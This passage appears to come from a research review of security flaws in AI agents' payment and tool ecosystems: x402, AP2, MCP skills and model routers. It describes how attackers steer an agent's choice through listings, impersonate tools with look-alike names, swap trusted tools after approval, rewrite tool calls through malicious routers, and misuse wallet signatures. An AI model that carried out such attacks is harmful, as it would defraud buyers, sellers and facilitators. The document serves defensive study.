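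In these attacks, the listing is genuine in every respect that a registry could verify: the seller published it, nobody altered it, and the address belongs to the seller. A signature would therefore be valid. The seller biases the agent's choice through the listing's text or by publishing many listings. Since a model makes that choice, the attack looks semantic in Louck's sense. Yet the three models' results for the crafted listing differ by only three percentage points, which is too little to tell them apart with at most 180 decisions each. Flooding would also work to some extent on an agent that chose at random. Replacing the model is therefore unlikely to be enough, and the catalog's operator has to address part of the problem through its ranking and registration rules.

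### Look-alike names and copied descriptions

A false entry can also borrow the identity of a service that people already trust. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, describes three ways of doing this with skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that extend what an agent can do:

- Typosquatting means registering a near-copy of a popular name, such as "weahter-api" for "weather-api".
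- Namespace squatting means claiming a name that people would expect a known organization to own.
- Dependency confusion means publishing a public package under the same name as a company's private one, so that the installer fetches the public version.

A misspelled name can fool a person or a model, but a program that looks up the correct name will not find the misspelled one. Dependency confusion is closer to a pure protocol-layer attack because the name is correct and the installer selects the wrong source by following its own rules.

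An attacker needs only a publisher's account for any of these, and some marketplaces require very little of publishers. According to Bhardwaj, as of February 2026 the marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, required no review or signature before publication, and a skill ran with all of the agent's system privileges. MCP has a related gap, since a server's list of tools does not declare what else each tool needs access to. A tool listed as a file search could also run other commands, and the protocol provides no way to detect this.

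Live services have the same problem with names. Unit 42, the threat research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a malicious MCP server can offer tools with the same names as legitimate ones, and an A2A agent can publish an Agent Card that imitates another agent's name and skills. Confusion can also arise by accident. *Deep Dive MCP and A2A Attack Vectors for AI Agents*, a post from software company Solo.io, gives the example of a hospital with one billing tool for administrators and another for clinicians. Both tools are genuine, but a model that picks the wrong one may disclose patient data.

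Unit 42 recommends signed Agent Cards and expects them to eliminate impersonation. Signing can do this only if the client already knows which key belongs to the real company. Otherwise, a look-alike agent can sign its card with its own key, and the signature will be valid.

A payment system has also faced a dispute over names. In August 2026, Cloudflare began letting customers claim wallet handles, which are unique usernames for dealing with merchants. According to its documentation, each account can have one handle. Soon afterwards, InfoQ reported complaints about squatting from the discussion site Hacker News. One commenter had found a company name and several variants already taken, and asked what purpose this could serve other than fraud or impersonation. Cloudflare did not use domain validation, which would have required people to prove that they control a company's web domain before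 claiming its name. Another commenter objected that Cloudflare had not given users advance notice, although Meta had done so when it handled reserved usernames.

These forum comments don't establish that anyone committed fraud. The wallets could not yet send money, so no payment could have been misdirected. A handle identifies the buyer, so a squatter could mislead merchants about who is paying but would not directly divert an agent's money to a false seller. Cloudflare accepts abuse reports about handles, but the rightful owner has to discover the problem and report it.

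### Tools that change after approval

A service with the right name and owner can still become dangerous later. In what security researchers call a rug pull, a useful tool gains users' trust and then changes its behavior. The owner may have planned the change from the start, or an attacker may have taken over the owner's account.

Users often approve a skill only once, and it can then read and write files, download code and open network connections without further approval. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "consent gap" between what users approve and what skills do. It cites a December 2025 demonstration in which Cato CTRL, a security research team, showed that an apparently harmless skill for making GIF images could silently download and run ransomware.

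A hash recorded at the time of approval would reveal later edits to the skill's own files. It would not cover code the skill downloads while running, or a component whose version the skill's author did not pin. A matching hash also does not mean that a skill is safe. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites work in which one malicious registry entry spread to every agent that installed community skills automatically. Hash checks could not detect the harm, because it lay in how the skill affected the agent's behavior.

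Changes to remote services are harder to detect. A remote MCP server runs on its owner's machine, so a client can store a hash of a tool's description but cannot inspect the program behind it. The owner can change the program without changing the description. Unit 42 points out that an A2A agent can also change both its internal logic and its Agent Card. A signature on the card offers little protection against this, since an owner who changes the card can also sign the new version.

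The available surveys show how much risky code the marketplaces contain, but not how often tools change. Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analyzed 31,132 of them after filtering. Another 7,353 of the collected entries pointed to code repositories that no longer existed, so a skill can stay listed after its code is gone. The researchers' scanner flagged 26.1% of the analyzed skills for at least one of 14 vulnerability patterns, and they estimate the true share is between 23% and 30%.

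In this study, "vulnerability" covers deliberate malware, careless programming, and potentially dangerous code that may have a legitimate purpose, such as security testing. A smaller group, 5.2% of the skills, had severe patterns that the researchers consider strong signs of malicious intent. None of the 14 patterns concerns look-alike names, and because the study examined a single snapshot, it could not detect tools that change later.

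Two of the patterns show how a skill could change without a new approval. In a sample of 1,218 skills, 156 relied on outside components without pinning their versions, and 67 downloaded and ran scripts from elsewhere. The researchers deliberately oversampled rare problems, so these counts do not reflect rates across the marketplaces as a whole.

Confirmed malware is much rarer than the 26.1% vulnerability rate might suggest. Bhardwaj cites a separate scan of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. Bhardwaj presents this as corroboration of the 26.1%, but one figure measures confirmed malware and the other measures vulnerabilities. Louck's paper applies the 26.1% to "MCP skill registries", although it is a share of individual skills. For MCP servers, Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 7.2% were vulnerable and 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning,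 meaning malicious instructions in a tool's description.

### Intermediaries between an agent and its model

An agent also needs an address for its own model. Some developers give it the address of a router, an intermediary service that provides access to models from several companies. A router can read every request and reply in full. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model provider protects its replies with a cryptographic check that would let the agent detect a change.

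A model's reply often contains a tool call, which tells the agent's software what to do next. A malicious router can alter the tool call after the model has written it, and the software will carry out the altered version, so the attack doesn't depend on the model. The router can also copy any passwords or keys that appear in the traffic. The attacker has to persuade a developer to use the router, but doesn't have to break into anything.

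Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 28 paid routers, bought on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley's blog post about the study, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers registered an account with each router, ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment, and carried out every tool call that came back. They also planted decoy credentials in the traffic to see whether anyone would use them.

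Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code. Seventeen, all free according to Crosley, used a planted credential for Amazon's cloud service. One router took cryptocurrency from a wallet after seeing its private key. That theft is the result most relevant to payments, because any wallet key that appears in an agent's conversation with a model is also visible to the router.

The nine routers make up 2.1% of the sample, which is probably an undercount. Crosley reports that two of them concealed their behavior: one acted only after 50 requests, and the other only in sessions that ran without human approval and involved either of two programming languages. A short test could easily miss a router that waits longer or has a narrower trigger. Only one paid router inserted code, which is little evidence on whether paying for access is safer. The sample came from informal sellers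 and free services, so the rate does not apply to agents that contact a model's developer directly.

Routers that appear honest can also expose their customers if they depend on a leaked key or a poorly secured service. Liu, Shou and colleagues tested this by leaking an OpenAI key and setting up weakly secured decoy services. Use of the key generated 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) and more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The decoys handled 2 billion tokens of billed usage and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. The researchers also counted 401 sessions in which the agent was already running in autonomous mode, so no person would have reviewed an altered command before the agent ran it.

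Louck describes two flaws in CoralOS as examples of this kind of attack, but they work differently. CoralOS sends its agents' requests to a model provider through its own proxy. The proxy is legitimate but doesn't enforce the operator's choice of model, so a caller can select a more expensive one and the operator pays for it. In Louck's test, the substitute cost 10.4 times as much as the model the operator had configured.

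## Payment destinations and what a wallet signature permits

An agent can find the right seller and still pay someone else. A blockchain address doesn't include a business name, so another part of the system has to supply the seller's correct address. The wallet then signs an authorization that lets another party move the buyer's money. A safe purchase requires both the correct address and a signature that permits only the payment the buyer approved.

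### An unverified address in an escrow

CoralOS can hire an agent that runs on someone else's server. It pays through a Solana blockchain escrow, which holds the buyer's money for a named beneficiary. CoralOS asks the remote server for the beneficiary's wallet address. Louck found that CoralOS accepts any address returned with a success status and passes it straight to the escrow. Nothing in the exchange ties the address to the server's identity.

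Louck compiled version 1.4.0 of CoralOS from source and ran its real lookup function against a rogue server. The function returned the attacker's address, which CoralOS then uses as the beneficiary. In a variant without the remote server, Louck supplied the attacker's address through the interface for starting a session, and CoralOS accepted it.

The proof stopped before any blockchain transfer for lack of test currency. Louck considers it sufficient, just as a tester can show that hostile input reaches a database query without stealing any data. The proof is enough to establish that the check is missing, but not whether a later step, such as releasing the escrow, would have revealed the wrong address before the money left.

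The harm also depends on who runs the remote server. A dishonest operator that the buyer chose to hire would collect the payment anyway. The missing address check matters more when an attacker has taken over or is impersonating an honest operator's server, because the buyer expects to pay the honest operator and cannot tell that the address is wrong. Version 1.4.0 has no way to detect this, so Louck recommends tying each payment address to an identifier with its own public key, which would let the software reject any address the key's owner has not authorized.

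### AP2's list of allowed payees

An AP2 Payment Mandate fixes the payee, the amount, the means of payment and the checkout it belongs to, according to *ActWithin* (2026), a paper on wrong payments in batches that a business delegates to an agent. An open mandate's list of allowed payees also limits which sellers the agent may pay.

Louck's claim that the specification leaves the list of allowed payees unenforced conflicts with the published text. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the payee "MUST be present in the allowed array". Aviv and colleagues also read the protocol as requiring each verifier to check the constraints assigned to its role, without relying on another party's assurance.

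Louck's paper is also inconsistent about the source of the flaw. One passage attributes it to the design, and another to AP2's argument validation, which is ordinary code that a developer can repair. Most likely, the sample software failed to apply a rule in the specification. Louck found the flaw by reading code from June 2026 and did not demonstrate it in a running system.

AP2's list contains merchants, and its amounts are in ordinary currency. When a payment goes through x402, the wallet signs for a blockchain address and a number of token units, which AP2's sample code copies from the seller's x402 terms. Even if the list is properly enforced, a verifier can therefore confirm that the merchant is on it without learning whether the address belongs to that merchant.

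Closing this gap requires a trusted record of which addresses each merchant uses. You et al. suggest that the wallet look up the address when the user approves the open mandate and store it for the rest of the session. Checking addresses by eye is a poor substitute because people often compare only the first and last digits, and attackers create look-alikes that match in those places.

### A permit that outlives its deadline

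A signature can also permit too much even when the payment address is correct. In You and colleagues' main example, a buyer asks an agent to order a coffee subscription from a shop called Bean & Byte, spending up to 25 USDC on Base and paying by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a permit that contains the shop's address, an amount of 25 USDC, the USDC contract on Base, and a Friday deadline. Every field matches the buyer's instructions.

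However, a permit creates an allowance rather than making a payment under EIP-2612, the standard that defines it. An allowance is a standing right for a named party, called the spender, to take up to a set amount from the buyer's balance. The address in the permit identifies the shop as the spender, and a spender can send the money to any address it chooses.

The deadline is also misleading, because it only limits when someone can submit the permit to the token's contract. After that, the allowance lasts until the buyer revokes it or the spender uses it up, so a thief who steals the shop's key a month later could send the buyer's 25 USDC anywhere.

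The loss here cannot exceed 25 USDC, but the buyer agreed to spend that sum only on coffee and only until Friday. If the order fell through, the buyer would reasonably assume that the permission had lapsed. The ERC-3009 authorization from the weather purchase avoids this problem because it names the recipient, works once and cannot move money after its end time.

### Defining what a signature allows

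You and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. They write a mandate as

M = (c, a, Y, K, [t₀, t₁])

where c is the blockchain, a is the asset, Y is the set of payee addresses, K is the total cap, and [t₀, t₁] is the time window. The mandate allows a series of transfers if each one takes place on c, in asset a, to an address in Y and within the window, and if the amounts add up to no more than K.

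The authority closure of a signed object s, written Auth(s), is the set of all series of transfers out of the buyer's account that a holder of s could cause. The holder can choose when to submit s, submit it repeatedly or split the amount, but has no other signature from the buyer. The object is safe only if

Auth(s) ⊆ Allowed(M)

which means that the mandate allows everything the holder could do.

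For the coffee order, c is Base, a is USDC, Y contains only the shop's address, K is 25,000,000 units, and the window ends on Friday. With the permit, Auth(s) includes a transfer of all 25,000,000 units to a thief a month later. This violates the payee and time limits, so the permit is unsafe. With a correctly filled-in ERC-3009 authorization, either the shop receives exactly 25 USDC within the window or no money moves, and the mandate allows both outcomes.

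The test assumes that the agent, the merchant, the facilitator and the spender could all be dishonest or compromised, but that the blockchain contracts and the wallet's own checking software are trustworthy. It does not cover theft of the buyer's key. Because a buyer who trusts the merchant has little reason to care where the merchant sends its money, You et al. also tried a relaxed version, in which money that a payee directs elsewhere counts as a payment to that payee. EIP-2612 permits still fail this version because their allowances never expire.

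A signed object passes the strict test only if it fixes the recipients, caps the total and confines every transfer to the mandate's window. Some common signature types cannot do this, whatever values they contain. Several of the types below use Permit2, a shared contract that users approve once and that can then move their tokens when it receives further signatures.

| Signed object | Possible recipients | Maximum amount | Time limit | Can it be safe? |
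|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-3009 authorization | The named payee | The signed amount, once | The signed window | Yes |
| x402 "exact" payment through Permit2 | The named payee | The signed amount, once | The signed window | Yes |
| x402 "upto" payment through Permit2 | The named payee | Any amount up to the signed maximum, once | The signed window | Yes |
| ERC-7710 delegation | Depends on its limits | Depends on its limits | Depends on its limits | Yes, with the right limits |
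| Permit2 transfer that names no payee | Anyone the spender chooses | The signed amount, once | The signed deadline | No |
| Permit2 allowance | Anyone the spender chooses | The signed amount in total | The allowance's expiry | No |
| EIP-2612 permit or ordinary token approval | Anyone the spender chooses | The signed amount in total | None, until the buyer revokes it | No |
| Signed transfer that another party holds | The named payee | The signed amount, once | None | No, if the mandate expires |

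The two x402 payments that use Permit2 are safe only with the right settlement contract. The signature covers an extra field that names the payee, but Permit2 itself does not act on that field. The settlement contract reads it and passes the destination to Permit2. A look-alike contract could accept the same signature, ignore the field and pay someone else, so the wallet must be able to identify trusted contracts.

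x402 does not normally request a signature like the one in the coffee example. You et al. list the standard signature requests in AP2's sample code and x402, and none uses a permit with the merchant as spender. x402 does sometimes request a permit, or even an unlimited approval, but the spender is Permit2, which cannot move the tokens without another signature. Only faulty or manipulated software would request the dangerous permit that names the merchant as spender.

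Delegations are a more immediate concern. An ERC-7710 delegation lets another party act through the buyer's account, within any limits the buyer sets. x402 accepts delegations, including reusable ones, and its specification calls for verifying them "entirely through simulation". A safe delegation must limit the amount, recipient and time. It must also allow only direct transfers, because one that permits approvals could give even the right recipient an allowance to spend anywhere.

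Recurring limits can also mislead buyers. A delegation that allows $10 a day for seven days permits $70 in total, but a buyer may think they approved a single $10 purchase.

### Why common checks miss unsafe signatures

You et al. tested several existing kinds of check on 2,130 signed objects of 13 types. They generated the objects themselves and gave each a mandate with a cap of $1 to $500 and an expiry between one hour and seven days away. On local copies of the relevant contracts, they ran 62,979 short programs that tried to misuse the objects, for example by submitting one late or more than once. An object counted as unsafe if any program caused a transfer outside its mandate; 1,680 were unsafe and 450 were safe.

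| Check | Unsafe objects accepted |
|---|---|
| Payee, amount, asset and blockchain match the mandate | 570 of 1,680 |
| The same fields and the expiry match | 295 of 1,680 |
| Every address is on an approved list, with further limits on amount, asset and blockchain | 646 of 1,680 |
| A simulated payment stays within the mandate | 840 of 1,680 |
| The same simulation leaves no allowance behind | 630 of 1,680 |
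| x402 verification, using terms that match the mandate | 120 of 780 |
| x402 verification, using the seller's own terms | 690 of 780 |

Matching fields fails because the same field can mean different things in different contracts. The address in an ERC-3009 authorization is where the money goes, while the address in a permit is the party who decides where it goes. One test used a permit for 285.09 USDC whose displayed fields were all acceptable. Its deadline was 30.8 hours after signing, well before the mandate expired. The test program submitted the permit immediately, waited until 30 days after the mandate expired, and then moved the full amount to an attacker's address.

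An x402 facilitator checks a payment only against the seller's terms, so it accepts a look-alike address, an inflated price or the wrong blockchain if those terms contain it. Honest terms removed most of the errors, but verification still accepted 120 unsafe objects because it compares the signed deadline with the current time rather than with the mandate's expiry.

Simulating the intended payment and checking the result can show that one use of a signature is acceptable, but whoever holds the signature may use it differently. Simulating a permit shows no change in the buyer's balance, because a permit only creates an allowance. Checking for leftover allowances catches that case but misses a reusable delegation or a signed transfer that someone can submit later.

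The displayed amount is also a poor guide to the possible loss. If faulty software makes an amount a trillion times too large, an ERC-3009 authorization for that amount fails because the buyer doesn't have the money. The same error in an allowance, a delegation or the maximum of an "upto" payment lets an attacker take the entire balance.

Combining two common checks still let through 265 unsafe objects. These passed both the comparison of fields and expiry and the list of approved addresses. You and colleagues call this their core finding, but the 265 vary widely in seriousness:

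- 90 were permits, Permit2 allowances or Permit2 transfers that let the spender choose the recipient.
- 90 became valid before the mandate's start time.
- 55 exceeded the cap by a few of the token's smallest units, each worth a millionth of a dollar in the case of USDC.
- 30 were pairs of authorizations for the same purchase, as a retry might produce, so the buyer could pay twice.

The first and last groups could cause real losses. The 55 objects that exceed the cap by tiny amounts break the mandate, but are useful mainly for testing whether a checker is exact.

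### The Closure checker and its test set

Closure, a wallet-side checker by You et al., works out what each signature allows. For a given object, it determines the blockchain, the asset, the possible recipients, the maximum total and when transfers could happen. It then compares these with the mandate. Closure doesn't rely on contracts or restrictions it doesn't recognize, so an unfamiliar object fails the check.

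Closure, which is about 230 lines of code, rejected all 1,680 unsafe objects and accepted all 450 safe ones. Its median decision time was at most 12 microseconds for every type of object, so it is fast enough to use.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same researchers wrote the checker, chose the kinds of error and wrote most of the attacks. Whenever the checker and the tests disagreed during development, the tests turned out to be wrong. The researchers say they settled each case by examining the contract's source code, which is the right method, but this process partly explains why the checker and the tests agree in the end.

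An automated tool that made up its own sequences of actions broke 49 of the 56 unsafe objects in a sample and none of the objects that Closure had accepted. Breaking the other seven required precise timing, a particular amount or a particular order of steps. A failed attack is therefore only modest evidence that an object is safe.

The stronger support is a mathematical proof that no holder can exceed the limits Closure computes. Its two main assumptions are that the trusted contracts behave as their source code specifies and that an ordinary token transfer takes effect as soon as the wallet sends it. The second assumption does not always hold, because a transfer can wait in a queue and has no expiry date. You et al. recommend that wallets refuse ordinary transfers when the mandate has a deadline.

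The researchers generated equal numbers of objects for each combination of error and type, so the 79% that were unsafe is not an estimate of how often unsafe signatures occur in practice. They also left out any other signatures or allowances the buyer might have given, except approvals of Permit2.

In a more realistic trial, they added Closure to x402's own TypeScript client and made purchases on local test blockchains. A payment of 25 USDC to the approved shop went through. Closure then refused to sign a payment of 25 USDC to a different payee and one of 26 USDC to the approved shop, although the client's own limit was 40 USDC.

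Closure works only if the wallet already holds the mandate in blockchain terms, so merchants must still be matched to addresses correctly. If the wallet's records list a thief's address for Bean & Byte, Closure will approve a payment to the thief.

### V12's audit of the x402 code

Closure compares a signature with a limit the user has approved. Until August 2026, x402's own client software set no spending limit by default. V12, a security company, reported this on 22 October as one of 25 flaws in x402's software development kits, the ready-made code that developers build into their clients, servers and facilitators. According to The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw* (2026), V12 rated three of the flaws critical and described those in detail.

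Antipov (2026) reports in *Отдали криптокошельки роботам?* that V12 rated another 13 findings as high severity and nine as medium or low. V12 sent the x402 developers the 16 critical and high-severity findings on 12 August and the other nine on 9 September. The x402 Foundation fixed all three critical flaws in releases dated 18 August, without publishing security advisories.

V12 sells automated code audits, so it benefits from alarming findings. No standard severity scores are available for the three critical flaws. The flaws are still well supported, since the foundation changed the code in response. Orbis AppSec, another security company, examined the changes and traced them to the August releases. V12 relied on code review and local tests, and neither it nor the foundation has reported any real attacks.

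The default x402 client set no spending limit. An x402 server can offer several ways to pay, each with its own token, amount and recipient, and the client took the first option on the list. A hostile server could therefore ask for the wallet's full balance of a supported token. The Hacker News adds that an earlier small payment could have revealed the wallet's address, which would let the server look up the balance before setting the amount.

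The attack worked only if the wallet signed automatically and the application set no limits of its own. These conditions narrow the risk, but x402 is designed for signing without a person present. Ordinary code selected the option and signed for it, so a more careful model would not have helped unless the application showed it the price first.

Since 18 August, the TypeScript, Python and Go clients have capped each payment at $1 by default and accepted only dollar stablecoins that the software recognizes. The cap greatly reduces the possible loss, but a seller of a $0.01 weather reading, for example, could still charge 100 times the proper price.

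The default cap also applies to each payment separately, so a hundred requests could cost $100. Developers have to set a total budget themselves. Base's *Call a paid service* recommends setting one cap per request and another for the whole session, and checking both before the wallet signs anything. It also advises keeping these limits independent of any instructions the service returns.

**A token approval accepted as a payment.** The second critical flaw harmed sellers. On Solana, only some instructions to a token program move tokens. The TypeScript facilitator code checked that a payment used an allowed token program, then treated the instruction as a transfer without checking its type. In V12's local test, the code accepted an approval, which lets another account spend tokens later but moves none immediately.

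A seller that relied on this code could deliver its product and receive no payment. The buyer needed a token account but no balance, and the facilitator would have paid the network fee. V12 did not send a live transaction. The Python and Go versions already checked the instruction type, and the fix made the TypeScript version do the same.

Like the buyer's wallet in the coffee example, the facilitator treats a standing permission as a single payment. This time the seller gets too little, rather than the buyer giving away too much. In both cases, the software reads the address and amount without checking what kind of instruction contains them.

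Some services let a client log in by signing a message with its wallet, using a system called Sign-In-With-X. The message names the site the login is for, but x402's client signed the message a server sent without checking that it named the site the client was visiting. A malicious server could therefore obtain a signature meant for a different site and try to log in there as the wallet's owner.

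A spending limit does not prevent this attack because the signature does not move any money. The client failed to check that it was signing only for the site it was connected to. V12's test confirmed that the client would sign for a different site, but V12 did not use such a signature to take over a real account.

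## Payments reused, lost or never settled

A purchase can go wrong even when the agent chooses the right seller and its wallet signs the right payment. A web server answers a request in milliseconds, but a blockchain takes seconds to record a payment, and the payment can fail in the meantime. Even a recorded payment can disappear in a reorganization, in which the network replaces its most recent blocks. This becomes less likely with each later block, and a payment counts as final once enough blocks, or confirmations, have followed it. If a payment fails or disappears, the seller can cancel an order that is still pending, but it can't take back data it has already sent, such as a weather reading.

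Li and colleagues define two properties that a payment system needs under these conditions. Authorization soundness means no service without final payment: the probability that a server delivers a resource whose payment never becomes final must be negligible. Payment–service correspondence means as many deliveries as payments. For each client C, resource r and payment p,

deliveries(C, r) = settlements(p)

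The seller loses if there are more deliveries than settled payments, and the agent's owner loses if a payment settles but nothing arrives. The researchers tested for both failures with more than 25,000 payment requests in 48 configurations, on local blockchains and on Base's public test network.

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, a separate paper from *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, use a finer division into five invariants, which are conditions that must always hold:

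- **Payment integrity.** Every delivery has a confirmed payment from the buyer to the seller.
- **Value consistency.** The payment covers the agreed price.
- **Context binding.** An authorization pays only for the resource it was meant for.
- **Authorization uniqueness.** An authorization pays for one request, however many requests carry it.
- **Execution conservation.** Costly work starts only after the payment is confirmed or the money is locked.

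Unlike any of the five, payment–service correspondence requires a seller to deliver once the buyer has paid, so it also covers the failures that hurt buyers.

### Service released before the payment is final

A seller that wants to respond quickly may deliver as soon as the facilitator has verified the payment, but it bears the loss if the payment later vanishes. Li and colleagues simulated this with honest facilitators and found that it happened in up to 5.18% of requests.

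The 5.18% figure is little evidence of how often this happens in practice, because it comes from a simulation in which the researchers set the chance of a reorganization at 5%. With 5,000 requests per condition, a true rate of 5% would usually produce a result between 4.4% and 5.6%, so the simulation roughly reproduced its input. The increase from 4.70% at 200 milliseconds of network delay to 5.18% at 400 could also be due to chance. The researchers saw no natural reorganizations on Base's test network, and they describe their figures as controlled estimates.

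The remedy is to wait for more blocks to confirm the payment. If the chance of a reorganization reaching k blocks deep falls as e^(−αk), where α depends on the blockchain, a seller can choose the smallest k that brings the risk below its target. Li and colleagues recommend at least 3 confirmations on Base for resources worth less than $1 and at least 12 for those worth more than $10. In their tests, the median time from delivery to finality was 6 seconds with 3 confirmations and 25 seconds with 12, which is long for a small purchase such as a one-cent weather reading. They suggest that sellers who need to be faster reserve the money first and settle afterwards.

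Ordinary settlement failures are probably a bigger problem than reorganizations. Wang and colleagues found that 1.99% of x402 settlement attempts on Base failed between October and December 2025. In 56% of these failures, the authorization had already been used or canceled, and in 39% the payer had too little money. Ling and colleagues found a failure rate of only about 0.02% in their own records. The samples differ, and a few heavy users can change the rate a lot. In Wang and colleagues' data, 57 senders caused more than a million failures. A seller loses its product to a failed settlement only if it has already delivered.

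Wang and colleagues found that an early version of x402's official kit for Flask, a Python web framework, returned the paid response after verifying the payment, even if settlement then failed. Ling and colleagues found that the Flask kit also settled a payment only when the server's reply carried a success code, so buyers who were redirected to a file stored elsewhere weren't charged. The other eight official adapters they examined didn't have this second flaw.

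Wang and colleagues propose that a seller's server should release a resource only after settlement succeeds and, if settlement fails, should undo any work it did after verification, such as placing an order. None of the seller kits they evaluated had a way to undo such work, so each developer has to write one.

### One payment, many deliveries

A blockchain accepts each ERC-3009 authorization only once, because the token's contract records the nonce. This protects the buyer from paying twice, but a web server may still deliver more than once if it answers several copies of a request before the first payment settles.

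Li and colleagues sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of one paid request to a live service on Base's test network. In the most successful round of the attack, the service delivered 248 times and collected one payment of $0.001. On the researchers' own test server, every copy produced another delivery. Adding a record of used payments eliminated the duplicates.

Ling and colleagues ran a similar test with real money, using Coinbase's facilitator and a seller they controlled. They sent 20 simultaneous requests in each of 50 rounds. Three rounds (6%) produced a duplicate delivery, and none produced more than two deliveries for one payment. This is far milder than the 248, which suggests the size of the loss depends heavily on how a service orders its steps. The problem also occurs outside research. They cite a bug report in which four of five simultaneous requests received the same proof of settlement.

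The seller loses in all of these cases because nothing marks the payment as taken before the server delivers. The two papers add this check in different places. Li and colleagues want the seller to claim each pair of payment and resource in a single indivisible step before delivering. They prove that no replay can succeed while the claim lasts, provided the server also rejects old payments and keeps each claim longer than it accepts a payment as fresh.

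Ling and colleagues propose putting the lock in the facilitator, which would mark a nonce as pending at verification and as used once the payment is confirmed. In March 2026, x402's developers merged a partial version for Solana, a cache that keeps a record of each payment for 120 seconds. A lock in the facilitator would protect many sellers at once, and Wang and colleagues found that only 6.8% of sellers used more than one facilitator. But the seller's own record is the more direct safeguard, because only the seller knows what it has delivered.

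Paid content can also leak without anyone reusing a payment. Many websites use a cache, which stores copies of responses and serves them to later visitors. Li and colleagues put nginx, a common web server, in front of a paid service and turned on nginx's caching. After one paid request, all 1,000 unpaid requests received the stored content. When the service marked its response as not to be stored, none did. Another server, Caddy, did not cache in its default setup and leaked nothing.

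One of the live test services also allowed public caching of its paid responses, so clients could retrieve them without paying. The seller loses the sale when this happens. One added line in the response prevents it, and web developers have long used that line for private pages, but none of the three software kits that Li and colleagues audited adds it by default.

### A payment proof moved to another resource

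The ERC-3009 authorization for the weather reading doesn't specify what the payment is for. If the same seller offers another resource for 0.01 USDC, the buyer can request the reading, sign the payment and then use the proof to obtain the other resource. Ling and colleagues tried this in 100 rounds against a test seller, and it worked every time.

x402 leaves it to the seller's software to match payments to resources. Ling and colleagues examined the official kits in four programming languages and found that none did so reliably:

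- The TypeScript and Python kits compared the network and the type of payment but not the resource.
- The Java kit checked the resource against a field that the buyer's signature doesn't cover, so anyone could change that field.
- The Go kit relied on the facilitator, which doesn't know what the buyer requested.

The seller still receives the full price but loses control over who gets what. A payment for a public reading might unlock a report with restricted access, or an item that is supposed to be sold out. In a June 2026 survey of Coinbase's catalog, 331 of 868 hosts (38%) offered several resources at the same price. These hosts could be open to such swaps, but the researchers did not test whether the sellers add their own checks. For many of them, a swap between two equally priced readings would do no harm.

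Ling and colleagues propose that the buyer also sign a hash of the complete request. The proof would then fail for any other resource, even if the seller's software never checked that the payment matched the resource. Wallets would have to change what they sign, so a seller cannot adopt this alone.

### Payment taken without service

The agent's owner loses money when a payment settles but the seller doesn't recognize it. Anyone who holds the kind of ERC-3009 authorization that x402 uses can submit it to the blockchain. A proxy or logging system that handles the agent's decrypted traffic could therefore submit the payment before the facilitator does. The facilitator's attempt then fails because the nonce has already been used, and the server responds that payment is still required.

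Li and colleagues confirmed this on a live test service, where the payer lost 0.0001 units of test currency and received nothing. They did not estimate how often the attack would succeed. The money still goes to the seller named in the signature, so an outside attacker pays a small network fee and gains nothing directly. The attack is therefore sabotage rather than theft, unless the seller is dishonest.

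ERC-3009 includes a second kind of authorization that only the payee can submit, and the standard recommends it for cases like this. Ling and colleagues point out that x402 requires the first kind, which others can submit, so a facilitator can submit payments on the seller's behalf. Li and colleagues propose keeping the facilitator but naming it in the authorization the buyer signs, so that the settlement contract can reject submissions from anyone else. x402's contract for "upto" payments through Permit2 already does this, but its contract for exact payments does not. The researchers reported the problem to Coinbase.

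The same loss can happen without an attacker. A facilitator may stop waiting and report a failure while the payment is pending, and the payment may then go through. Ling and colleagues cite a bug report about such a case on Base. A seller could catch both problems by looking for the payment on the blockchain before refusing to deliver.

### What facilitators fail to check

Most sellers leave these checks to a facilitator. Wang and colleagues derived eight rules facilitators should follow and built a tool that sends them altered payments and compares their replies with what happens on the blockchain. They tested the 15 facilitators that handle nearly all x402 transactions and found 49 violations, with at least one in every facilitator.

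| Rule for the facilitator | Facilitators that broke it |
|---|---|
| Reject a payment that doesn't match the seller's terms | 1 |
| Reject a payment without a genuine signature from the payer | 1 |
| Reject an expired authorization | 3 |
| Report success only when the payment has settled | 1 |
| Reject payments that are worthless or cannot settle | 14 |
| Limit the network fees it will pay | 6 |
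| Repeat the checks just before settlement | 14 |
| Settle only payments whose effects are explicitly allowed | 9 |

The first four rules protect the seller from nonpayment, and few facilitators broke them. Most violations concern the other four, which largely protect the facilitator's own money. For example, several facilitators would settle a payment of zero, which moves no money but costs the facilitator a fee. The Solana flaw in which x402's code accepted an approval as a payment would break the last rule in the table.

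From these violations, Wang and colleagues derived 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Each is a pairing of one facilitator with one kind of attack.

| Attack | Facilitators affected | Demonstrated directly | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service without payment | 12 | 2 | The seller |
| Theft of the facilitator's assets | 1 | 1 | The facilitator |
| Excessive network fees | 3 | 3 | The facilitator |
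| Denial of service through failing settlements | 15 | 0 | The facilitator, then its sellers and their customers |

The researchers demonstrated only six of the 31 and classed the rest as high risk. They had good reason not to test the rest fully, since that would have meant exhausting a working facilitator or taking goods from real sellers. But calling all 31 "vulnerabilities" overstates the evidence. The ten undemonstrated cases of free service would cause a loss only if sellers deliver before payment settles.

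In one of the two confirmed cases of free service, the facilitator did not check the buyer's balance and reported that both verification and settlement had succeeded. In the other, it accepted a payment proof that had already been used successfully. Even a seller that waited for settlement would have provided the service for free in both cases, because the facilitator's response was wrong.

Some wallets are themselves blockchain programs, and a buyer can pay from one before it exists by including instructions for creating it. One of the largest facilitators carried out these instructions without checking that they created a wallet, so an attacker could have used them to move the facilitator's own tokens. The researchers showed that they could obtain an approval to spend tokens, but they took nothing. The company acknowledged the flaw and was deploying a fix when the researchers published.

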